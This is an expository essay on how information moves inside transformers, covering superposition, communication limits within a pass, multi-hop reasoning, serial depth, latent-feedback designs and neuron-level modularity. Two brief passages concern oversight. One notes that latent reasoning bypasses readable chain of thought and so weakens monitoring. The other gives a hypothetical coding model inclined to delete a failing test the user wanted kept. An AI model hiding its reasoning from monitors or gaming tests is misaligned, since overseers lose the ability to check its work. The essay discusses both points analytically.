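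Shi and colleagues report that in 2026 Garg and coauthors nearly settled how much width this guarantee requires when one fixed set of weights reads each feature. The width grows almost with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the number of possible features. Searching for the sparsest set of features that could have produced the stream needs a width that grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A neuron cannot run such a search, since it computes one weighted sum and applies a simple function to it.

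Computing new features from existing ones takes more network capacity than storing features does. Suppose a layer has to detect M chosen pairs of features, such as "singular subject" together with "verb comes next", and output the answers in a specified order. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved limits for this task in 2024 with a counting argument. There are so many possible ordered lists of pairs that it takes about M log M bits to specify one. The network's weights must contain that information, and a network with a fixed number of layers of width d has only about d² weights.

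The main bounds are as follows, leaving out constant factors and treating the permitted error as fixed.

| Task | Necessary width |
|---|---|
| Read any k active features out of N, with fixed weights for each feature | Roughly k² log N |
| Recover the same features by searching for the sparsest explanation | k log(N/k) suffices |
| Be able to compute any ordered list of M feature pairs, with at most two inputs active | Between √(M log M) and √M · log M |

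A stream of width d could therefore store a number of features that grows exponentially with d, if few are active at once, but a network of fixed depth can compute at most about d²/log d arbitrary pairs. With d = 4,096, that would be 1.4 million pairs if the constant factor were 1, though the real constant could be quite different. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to handle any list of pairs, and a particular useful list may need a much smaller network.

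One such case is detecting every possible pair of active features. Hänni and coauthors showed in 2024 that a layer can do this if each neuron is connected to a random selection of features and responds only when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair then shows whether that pair is active. If each feature has its own input, the necessary width grows only with the eighth power of log N, where N is the number of features. For a million features, that is about 25 billion, so the theorem is not a practical design.

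Training does not always find efficient arrangements. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions. When training penalized the square of each error, the network computed half of the functions well and ignored the others. When training penalized large errors more heavily, the network spread the work across shared neurons and computed all 100 functions with moderate errors. In the first case, half of the information was lost because of how the training objective penalized errors, much as a manager can neglect part of the job because of how a bonus is calculated.

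### Widening the stream

If crosstalk limits language models, wider ones should predict text better. In one small model of superposition, prediction error falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, because the average squared overlap does too. Shi and colleagues report a similar trend in open-weight language models, whose error falls as d to the power −0.91. But wider models usually have more of everything else, so the match does not prove that reduced crosstalk causes the improvement.

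Hyper-connections are a cleaner test, because they widen the stream by adding parallel streams but keep the layers' own calculations the same size. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models with a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.811 for an ordinary model, 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight, so there was little improvement beyond four. In a model with seven billion parameters, four streams made training 1.8 times as fast.

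DeepSeek's constrained version gave similar benefits at a larger scale. In the 27-billion-parameter model of Xie and colleagues, it raised scores from 47.0 to 53.9 on a reading comprehension test and from 46.7 to 53.8 on school mathematics problems, but training took 6.7% longer. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* reports an average of 62.9 on 14 tests for a 30-billion-parameter model with this design, compared with 59.3 for an ordinary one.

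These gains suggest that a single stream does restrict the model. Zhu and colleagues propose that in ordinary transformers, the inputs to neighboring layers become very similar, so each additional layer contributes little. Hyper-connections made those inputs more varied, so the gains don't necessarily show that the single stream was too full.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* tests whether adding streams helps when layers cannot use them selectively. In a model with 15 billion parameters and four streams, every layer had to read the plain average of the streams and write equally to all of them. The model scored 52.5 on five tests, almost the same as an ordinary model's 52.4. This is expected because constrained mixing preserves the average, so the layers received the same input as from a single stream. When layers could read from and write to each stream in different amounts, the score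 rose to 55.4, even without any mixing between the streams. Selective access lets a layer leave out earlier results that it does not need, which could reduce crosstalk and make its input more varied.

*xHC* (2026) investigated why gains stop at about four streams. Going from four to 16 constrained streams in a model with 2.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by only 0.006 and took 32% more computation. Its explanation is that each layer still writes one result and can vary only how much of that result it adds to each stream. The redesigned version adds information from neighboring tokens to what some layers write, and updates only four of the 16 streams at a time. Going from four to 16 streams then lowered the loss by 0.012 with 4% more computation. An ordinary model needed 1.5 times as much computation as this version to reach the same loss.

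Some of the added capacity can go unused because of how training starts. Hyper-connections normally begin with identical copies of one stream, and Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a small early advantage for one copy reinforces itself. Making the copies slightly different at the start reduced the dominance of a single stream and improved predictions. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which disabled streams and then restored them, found that some duplicated each other while others were complementary.

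### A few strong directions

There is also evidence that networks favor a very small part of the stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated how a tiny change in the stream at the first layer would affect the stream after the last one. Some directions of change grow along the way and others shrink. If gᵢ is the factor by which direction i grows or shrinks, and pᵢ is gᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared factors, the effective number of directions is

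exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The number of effective directions is 4,096 if all directions in a stream of that width grow equally, and 1 if only one survives. It was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 for a Gemma model. OLMo had about 326 effective directions before training and about 42 afterwards, so training produced most of the narrowing.

This is better read as evidence that the final state is much more sensitive to a few directions than to the rest. Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in interpreting it as an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. The formula squares the factors, which gives the strongest directions most of the weight. If one direction grows 30-fold and 100 others pass through unchanged, the formula gives about 2.2, even though all 101 survive. The calculation also covers only tiny changes, and changing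 a word in the text makes a large one.

The weaker directions can still be essential. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) found that the calculations in attention heads also concentrate on few directions, yet removing the others destroyed text quality. How strongly activity concentrates depends partly on the training method. *ResBM* (2026) reports that activity spreads over more directions with Muon, a newer method, than with the widely used AdamW.

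### Is crosstalk like a bad report?

One objection to the bandwidth argument is that superposition does to a network what lossy reporting does to a company. The comparison is partly right. A manager can follow only so many issues in a week, and a stream can carry only so many active features before their readings become unreliable. In both cases, the receiver may miss something real or respond to something that isn't there, and the nominal bandwidth doesn't reflect these errors.

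But the errors arise differently. The pump factory supervisor's log entry, "some seal failures, line 3", left out the heat, so no reader could recover it from the log. Crosstalk leaves the detail in the stream but adds other signals on top, so how well a reader recovers it depends on the reader's weights. If a later part erases some of those other signals, even a reader with worse weights gets a better estimate.

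People and networks also differ in how they handle rare information. In the chains of retelling that Bartlett studied, unexpected details were the first to disappear. In superposition, rare features are the easiest to store, since they seldom occur at the same time as the features that share their directions. A network can still lack a feature for seals that leak in the heat, and so never put that information into the stream, because something so rare has little effect on the average error that training reduces.

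The greatest difference is that a message in Williamson's hierarchy degrades as it passes through more levels, while a signal in the residual stream loses nothing just by passing through more layers. Crosstalk grows only if those layers add other signals. If the number of other active features rises from 100 to 400 along the way, the crosstalk in a 4,096-dimensional stream doubles from 0.16 to 0.31, whether one layer adds all 300 or several layers do.

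Crosstalk can build up across layers when each layer computes something new from the previous layer's slightly wrong result, because reading that result introduces further errors. To prevent this, Hänni and coauthors' design for long calculations follows each computing layer with one that only cleans up the result, which doubles the number of layers.

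## How much a network can combine in one pass

Widening the residual stream gives a network more room for information at each token position, but two restrictions still limit how information moves within a pass. Only attention heads can carry information between positions, and they cannot read from later positions. The layers also run in order, so an earlier layer cannot use a later layer's result in the same pass.

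### Summaries for an unknown question

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, turned the first restriction into a mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Cut an input of n tokens, x₁ … xₙ, after any token k. Only two things may cross from the earlier part to the later one:

- a summary of at most a bits, which a function f computes from the earlier part alone
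- at most b tokens of the earlier part, which an attention function g picks in view of the later part, judging each token separately

A final function h receives the summary, the set G of picked tokens and the whole later part. It has to produce the right answer p, wherever the cut falls:

h(f(x₁ … x_k), G, x_{k+1} … xₙ, k) = p(x₁ … xₙ).

If g picks more than b tokens, h receives only b of them, and its output must be correct whichever b it receives. All three functions can be arbitrarily powerful, so a BAPO can fail only because it can't communicate enough information.

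Early positions in a transformer cannot read ahead, so the function f cannot use the later part of the input, and the results at those positions have to be useful whatever comes next. The shift supervisor at the pump factory had the same difficulty when writing the weekly log, because nobody had asked about heat yet.

In the problem INDEX, the input is a list followed by a position, and the answer is the item at that position. Suppose the list is 117, 30, 169, 113, 52, 168 and the position is 3. If the cut comes after 113, g receives the position and can pick 169. If the cut comes before 169, the item is already in the later part. So g needs at most one picked token and no summary, however long the list is. Without attention, f would have to send the entire list, since any item could be the answer.

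MAJORITY asks whether a list of binary digits has more ones than zeros. Here f can count the ones in the earlier part and send the total. For a list of 200 digits, the earlier part has at most 199, so there are 200 possible totals and ⌈log₂ 200⌉ = 8 bits are enough. (A cleverer code needs only seven, because no cut requires h to distinguish more than 101 cases.)

A much shorter summary would fail. Suppose the cut is in the middle and f sends the same message for 40 ones as for 41. If the later half has 60 ones, the totals are 100 and 101, and only 101 is a majority. But h receives the same message in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Picking a few digits doesn't help either. Schnabel and colleagues prove that whichever digits are picked, some lists match on those digits but have different answers.

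A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. INDEX is easy. MAJORITY is only barely hard, since a list of a million digits would still need only 20 bits. REACHABILITY needs much more. It gives a list of one-way links between points and asks whether a route leads from one named point to another. The names come last, so the earlier positions have no information about which links will matter.

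### Tests on lists and graphs

Schnabel and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Each condition had 100 random instances, with input lengths of about 6, 50, 100 and 200.

Most models did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, their accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at length 200 no model did better than guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones but showed the same decline.

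More practical tasks gave similar results. The models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review among positive ones, which resembles INDEX, than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also had trouble tracing a value through a chain of assignments in code, a special case of REACHABILITY.

Letting the models write up to about 250 words before answering helped modestly. OpenAI's o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well on the hard problems, but they write long chains of thought, sometimes more than 10,000 tokens. In theory, enough written steps can remove the communication limit altogether, so that a BAPO with a two-bit summary and three picked tokens can solve any problem a computer can.

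### Why eight bits did not get through

A stream of 8,192 numbers has a nominal capacity more than 16,000 times the eight bits that MAJORITY requires. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that the effective bandwidth of these models is a small constant, but say they do not know why. They suggest that a small bandwidth might even be useful, if a network that keeps less exact detail about its input generalizes better.

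The test may understate the models' ability, because in the longest lists the majority digit led by only 101 to 100. A model whose internal count was typically off by five would be right only 54% of the time, and 100 instances are too few to distinguish that from guessing. The same model would almost never be wrong about a list with 120 ones and 81 zeros. Performance at chance level therefore shows that an exact count did not reach the output, but a rough one may have.

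Alternatively, the channel may be wide enough, but the models may not have learned to use it this way. A single attention head that gives equal weight to all 201 digits would compute the share of ones, which is 0.5025 or 0.4975, and later neurons would only need to tell these two values apart. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires such precision, so training puts little pressure on a model to develop that head.

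PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, supports this explanation. One bit is enough to record whether the count so far is odd or even, so the problem is BAPO-easy. Yet Schnabel and colleagues cite a finding by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin that transformers struggle to learn a solution that works at all lengths, because changing any single digit changes the answer. If bandwidth were the only obstacle, PARITY should be easier than MAJORITY. Evidently, a low bandwidth requirement does not guarantee that training will produce a solution.

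An organization could easily compute MAJORITY. To find out whether most of its 200 branches support a plan, head office can have a clerk phone them in turn and keep a written tally. The clerk succeeds with a far narrower channel than a transformer's because the clerk knows what to write down.

### The price of writing it out

The clerk has to make 200 calls, though, and a model's chain of thought also grows with the list. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved that a BAPO with fixed bandwidth must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the input's length to solve MAJORITY, REACHABILITY or a problem about matching numbers. Their proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but look identical to the BAPO at every step if it writes too few tokens. It then writes the same text for both inputs and gives the same answer.

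They also found a loophole in the original model. If a BAPO writes out a second copy of its input, every cut leaves a complete copy on one side. Since f and h have unlimited power, whichever has that copy can solve the problem, and one bit is enough to pass on the answer. No real transformer could do this, so they required f's summary to be computable under the same communication limits.

Their experiments tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on 500 instances of each problem at each size. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell quickly to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, even at the lowest setting, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on MAJORITY with 101 digits but was right only about 75% of the time.

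Tomlinson and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and had it write a fixed number of words before answering. On REACHABILITY and the matching problem, 50 or 100 words only partly closed the accuracy gap, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the largest inputs. On MAJORITY, the model often ignored an instruction to count digit by digit and gave a total directly, which was sometimes wrong. It evidently had the ability to count, since it did so reliably in its internal reasoning.

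### Two facts in the right order

The second restriction, that results move only upwards through the layers, can prevent a model from combining two facts in one pass. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to find John Lennon and then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. If it stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the pass has already left layer 10 by the time "John Lennon" appears in the stream. A chain of thought avoids the problem because once the model has written "John Lennon", the next pass starts with that name at the bottom layer.

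*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this explanation by copying the stream's state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and running the rest of the pass again. For 32% to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, depending on the model and position, at least one such transfer produced the correct answer. A model with 40 layers has 780 possible transfers, so some of the successes may be luck. Still, the result suggests that useful information appeared too late in many passes.

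In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts so the models could not have memorized the combined answers. For example, a model learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. Four models, including GPT-4o, knew the individual facts and mostly answered correctly with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one.

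If facts were randomly distributed over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so poor ordering alone would give an accuracy of about 50%. To test the role of order, the researchers trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12–24, but the model still failed.

The model succeeded on some questions when both facts had appeared in the same document or were in the prompt. When only the first fact was invented ("Nadia's favorite programming language is Scala") and the model already knew the second (who created Scala), it answered about 20% of the combined questions. It knew roughly 65% of the second facts, so it combined about a third of the pairs it could have. Balesni and colleagues suspected that learning the first fact teaches a model to represent "Hay" as a word to output next, while the second lookup needs "Hay" represented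 as a person to look up.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence for this. In one example, a model learns that someone is now a citizen of Japan, then has to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples), Qwen2.5-7B could state such new facts but answered only 30% of questions like this correctly, compared with 54% of the same questions with its original facts. Many of the wrong answers in these experiments were the intermediate item, such as "Japan" instead of a person.

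After fine-tuning, the part of the stream that should have represented the new country was no closer to the model's usual representation of "Japan" than before. When Shi inserted that usual representation at a suitable layer, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from 21–28% to about 55%. In the unedited model, inserting the right item worked in early to middle layers but not in late ones. The order of the layers therefore matters, but fine-tuning had also stored the fact in a form that the later layers could not use. Adding a training term that corrected the form raised accuracy on the original questions to 71%.

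This failure resembles the misunderstandings between departments with different vocabularies. The common code that a network's parts develop in their original training may not extend to separate facts the network learns later. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) similarly explains that training can fit the two facts using unrelated features, which leaves nothing to connect them.

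Too few layers cannot be the main reason for all such failures. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models guessed when a prompt contained distracting statements besides the two they needed. A transformer with only three layers also guessed at first, then abruptly learned to answer every question correctly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, were right about 50% of the time when they had to combine two statements from a prompt of seven short sentences. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, and most of the models' advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Three layers are therefore enough with suitable training, but models seem to learn this skill slowly from general text.

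Larger models have become better at combining facts within a pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Without writing any steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combined two facts, but 34% of those that combined three. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 31% to 7%.

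### Counting the steps

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of how many steps a pass allows, since layers differ in how much they do. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed counting elementary operations instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without producing anything people can read, where each operation needs the result of the one before. An operation takes at most two inputs, so adding eight numbers has a depth of three, just as Radner's eight clerks would need three rounds to combine their sales figures.

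The calculation gives upper limits, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same result. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits run from 4,490 for the smallest model they calculated to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

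where L is the number of layers, d the width of the stream and S the length of the text in tokens.

For 50 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 50 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 4,300. Doubling the width raises it to 4,500, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 8,600. A wider stream therefore adds a lot of nominal bandwidth but almost no depth. Most of the 4,300 operations are additions inside weighted sums, so the number of successive reasoning steps in a pass is probably much closer to 50.

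Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a chain of thought that exceeded 17,000. OpenAI does not publish its models' designs, but its chief scientist said the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Recent models have become better at long problems mainly by writing more.

### What a written token carries

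At the end of a pass, the model reduces the top of the stream to one choice from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits, about 1/7,700 of the nominal capacity of a stream with 8,192 numbers. Most tokens carry less than 17 bits because they are partly predictable. A token that had a 90% chance of coming next carries 0.15 bits.

The model also stores intermediate results from each position, and attention heads can read them in later passes. But as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, these results are "depth-frozen", meaning that a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it. At the next token, layer 41 can use a result from layer 40 but layer 5 cannot, because only the written token returns to the bottom layer.

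Chain of thought therefore restores depth rather than bandwidth. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can send at most 17,000 bits back to its first layer, but it can pass a result through up to 50,000 layers in sequence. This works well for MAJORITY, because the running count fits in one token and each step only has to add the next digit. It works less well when an intermediate result takes many words to describe, such as a detailed comparison of several plans. The model then has to write a long description or work out the details it left out again in the next pass.

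### Reasoning without words

Latent-reasoning designs let a network pass its internal state back to earlier layers without putting it into words. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the first layer receives a combination of the latest token's embedding e and the previous position's top-layer state h:

u = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

W_H and W_G are learned weights. σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, so the token controls how much of each number in the state gets through.

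Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models of this kind on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and the feedback added less than 1% to the computation per token. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, which would be expected if some of the text in ordinary reasoning serves only to carry information from one pass to the next.

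Such a model is harder to train than an ordinary transformer, which can process all positions of a training text at once. With feedback, each position has to wait for the one before. The team approximated the feedback by passing the whole text through the network two or three times. Models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in only 3% of the training batches fixed this.

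*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives layers access to separate intermediate results from the previous token's pass, as well as its final state. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) adds "latent thought tokens", which give the network extra passes before it writes the next word. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times in a row.

A network that can send results back to its early layers may not learn to do so. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard looped transformer answered almost none of their questions about unfamiliar combinations of two facts. They then built three versions that pass the intermediate answer to the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which a network normally receives words. Two of them answered almost perfectly when training covered only the answers. When training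 covered every token, as it does in ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

For the 50-layer model above, the designs differ as follows over 1,000 tokens.

| Design | What returns to the first layer | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with chain of thought | One token, at most 17 bits | 4,300 |
| The same layers run four times per token | The stream within each pass, and one token between passes | 17,200 |
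| Latent feedback at every token | One token and 8,192 numbers | Up to 4.3 million |

The feedback design increases the bandwidth between steps without allowing more steps in total than an ordinary chain of thought of the same length. The steps also no longer have to pass through readable text, which worries Sheffield and colleagues because people currently monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but greater depth may be one reason. Sheffield and colleagues' measure would miss some losses of monitorability, because it counts written tokens as readable even when training has made the text hard to follow.

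### Tokens and memos

A chain of thought resembles an organization's written memos. Both leave out most of what the writer knew, but they last, and many readers can use them. Memos also let people split a long task into steps that each fit into one person's attention, as the clerk's tally does.

The same network writes and reads a model's notes, so there is less risk than in a firm that the reader will understand a word differently from the writer. A model can also write faster than people speak. At 50 tokens a second, it could write up to 850 bits a second, compared with about 39 for speech, but the true difference is smaller because real text is predictable.

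In many firms, memos and reports carry most of what one department learns about another. In a transformer, the residual stream and the attention heads carry most of the information between parts of the network, which needs a written token only to send a result back to the first layer. An office tower would work similarly if staff could open any file from the floors below them but needed a memo to tell a lower floor what they had found.

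This affects how well a network can reconcile competing considerations before it acts. Suppose the early layers of a coding model favor deleting a failing test, and a late layer detects that the user asked to keep all tests. The late layer can still add enough to the residual stream to change the next token, much as a director can veto a plan on the morning of its launch. But it can't make the early layers compute a better repair unless the model writes something like "the tests must stay" and runs another pass.

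## Specialized groups of neurons in trained networks

A network whose parts all share one high-bandwidth channel could still divide into groups of neurons that work largely on their own, just as accountants in an open-plan office still do the accounts. If trained networks do this, they may resemble companies more than the bandwidth argument implies. People call such networks "modular", but they use the word for three properties that need not occur together.

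Structural modularity means that a system has many connections within its groups and few between them. A bank's two call centers are structurally separate if they rarely phone each other, even if they answer the same questions. Functional specialization means that different groups do different jobs, however connected they are. A grill cook and a pastry cook who talk all evening are specialized without being structurally separate. Restricted access, or information encapsulation, means that a group can't access information held outside it, as when a teacher marks exam papers without seeing the names.

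People in different specialized groups within an organization could all want the same thing, so modules in a network are not by themselves evidence of separate goals.

### Which neurons a task depends on

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for functional specialization in six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 short tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

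Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". To find the neurons behind this choice, the MIT team used attribution patching, which gives each neuron the score

(z − z′) × g.

Here z is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, z′ is its activity on the alternative, and g is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the neuron's activity rises slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A neuron scores zero if its activity is the same on both prompts or has no influence on the verb. The score is an estimate, because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activity, but it avoids testing neurons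 one by one, which would take far too long because these models have over a million each.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains, so a task shares roughly 23% of its top neurons with another task in its domain and 6% with a task outside it. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1% of their neurons, so even tasks from different domains share almost 60 times as many as expected by chance.

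Next, the team tested whether these neurons affect the model's answers. They took the top neurons for one task and, during another task, set their activity to what it would have been on the alternative version of the prompt. If the neurons contribute to the answer that a rubber duck floats, this change should push the model towards "sinks". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they did not.

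| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so it largely determines the average of 25.9. If every domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. The difference for social reasoning is small enough that it could be due to chance.

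The results also depend on how the neurons are disrupted. In one model, the team set them to zero or to their average activity, which removes their information without adding false information. Same-domain losses were then only 1.5 to 8.5 points, compared with 5.6 to 32.9 for the original method. The model evidently manages fairly well without these neurons, much as a missing sales forecast usually does less damage than a wrong one.

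Setting the language neurons to zero lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points. This suggests that physical reasoning depends little on those neurons, which the swapping test alone couldn't show. The prompts about a floating duck and a sinking chain have similar grammar, so swapping the language neurons' activity between them might change little even if physical reasoning depended on those neurons.

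### Reasoning or wording?

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, with physical tasks mentioning objects and materials and social tasks mentioning people and feelings. So Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% in the other domains, where guessing would get 25%. It scored below chance there because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Its same-domain overlap was 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

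This suggests that the groups depend on a model's ability to do the tasks. The comparison is rough, though, because 0.1% of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons is only 37.

The team also sorted the tasks automatically into four groups and scored how well these matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Sorting by shared neurons scored 0.78. Sorting by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39, using a program that compares the meanings of whole sentences. After the team accounted for similarity in meaning, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks from different domains. But this difference was about a third as large as when the team accounted only for the words in the prompts, so meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

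The prompt format may explain some more of it, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. In six other language models, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for open-ended text on the same subject. The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 35%, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

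### What the top 0.1% leaves out

The division is much less clear among the other 99.9% of neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of only 1.4. They repeated the interference with this larger group in only one model, where performance fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. The models seem to have a small number of highly specialized neurons and many others that contribute to several kinds of task.

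The study also measures only neurons, and only at the last position of the prompt. It leaves out attention heads, so it can't show how much the groups communicate.

Differences in cutoffs help explain a seemingly opposite result. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) calculated how each neuron's activity was divided among four subject areas in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A neuron with no preference would have 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons reached 60% for any subject, but a simple classifier could identify the subject from the network's activity more than 85% of the time, so the subject was present in the network without a separate group of neurons to handle it.

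Yet when they silenced the 2% of neurons that most favored a subject, accuracy in that subject fell up to 2.4 times as much as in the others. Han and colleagues' ratio was 4.7 for the top 1% of neurons and 2.6 for the top 5%. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but at similar cutoffs their results differ less than their titles suggest.

Armstrong and colleagues found much sharper divisions between English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Silencing the 2% of neurons that most favored one of these languages typically made the model assign the correct next token in that language a probability 6 to 29 times lower, depending on the model, and barely affected the other three. They suggest this is because Chinese text and code use different tokens, so training on them adjusts different neurons, while English questions about biology and physics use mostly the same words.

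The groups don't always match human categories. For example, silencing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points on mathematics problems written in English.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, report more clearly separated modules in models of a similar size. However, their method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, which creates some of the separation they report.

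### Narrowing the channel between two modules

These studies can't show how channel width affects specialization, because all transformers have wide channels. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, varied the width in a much smaller network with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. A module can recognize its own digit without help and needs only one bit from the other module, which indicates whether the other digit is odd or even.

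Each module has all 625 possible internal connections (25 × 25). Only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules exists. The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that run inside modules minus the share that would do so by chance. Here the shares are 1/(1 + p) and ½, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

| Connections in each direction | p | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
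|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 62 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 99.8% | 0.50 |

To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman trained a separate program to identify each digit from the state of one module. Suppose both modules behave alike, and the program identifies a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other module's digit 55% of the time. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so specialization is (0.91 − 0.55) / 0.9 = 0.4. Specialization is 1 if a module's state reveals its own digit perfectly and nothing about the other one.

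At p = 0.1, Q was already 0.41 and nine out of ten connections ran inside a module, but the modules were only weakly specialized. Specialization rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separate. Part of the reason may be that the task requires so little communication. Sixty-two connections can carry far more than one bit, so much unnecessary information about each digit can reach the other module. Q hardly reflects this capacity, since going from 62 connections to one narrows the channel by a factor of 62 but raises Q by only 0.09.

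The measure of specialization is based on the information a module holds, so any communication about the digits tends to lower it. By this standard, a salesperson who hears the factory's production figures becomes less specialized in sales. But the weak specialization is not just a result of this measure, because Béna and Goodman found similar trends when they disabled one module to see which digit the network could no longer identify, and when they measured how each module's state responded to a change of digit.

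Other conditions besides a narrow channel affected specialization. When both modules saw both digits, they specialized mainly if they had too few neurons to recognize both. They did not specialize when the two digits were usually the same, because one could then usually be inferred from the other. The modules specialized more when they had to recognize different sets of letters.

The arrangement of the output also mattered. When each module produced its own answer and the network used the one with the higher confidence, a single module often ended up determining all the network's answers. That module then needed information about both digits, much as a head office needs reports from a branch.

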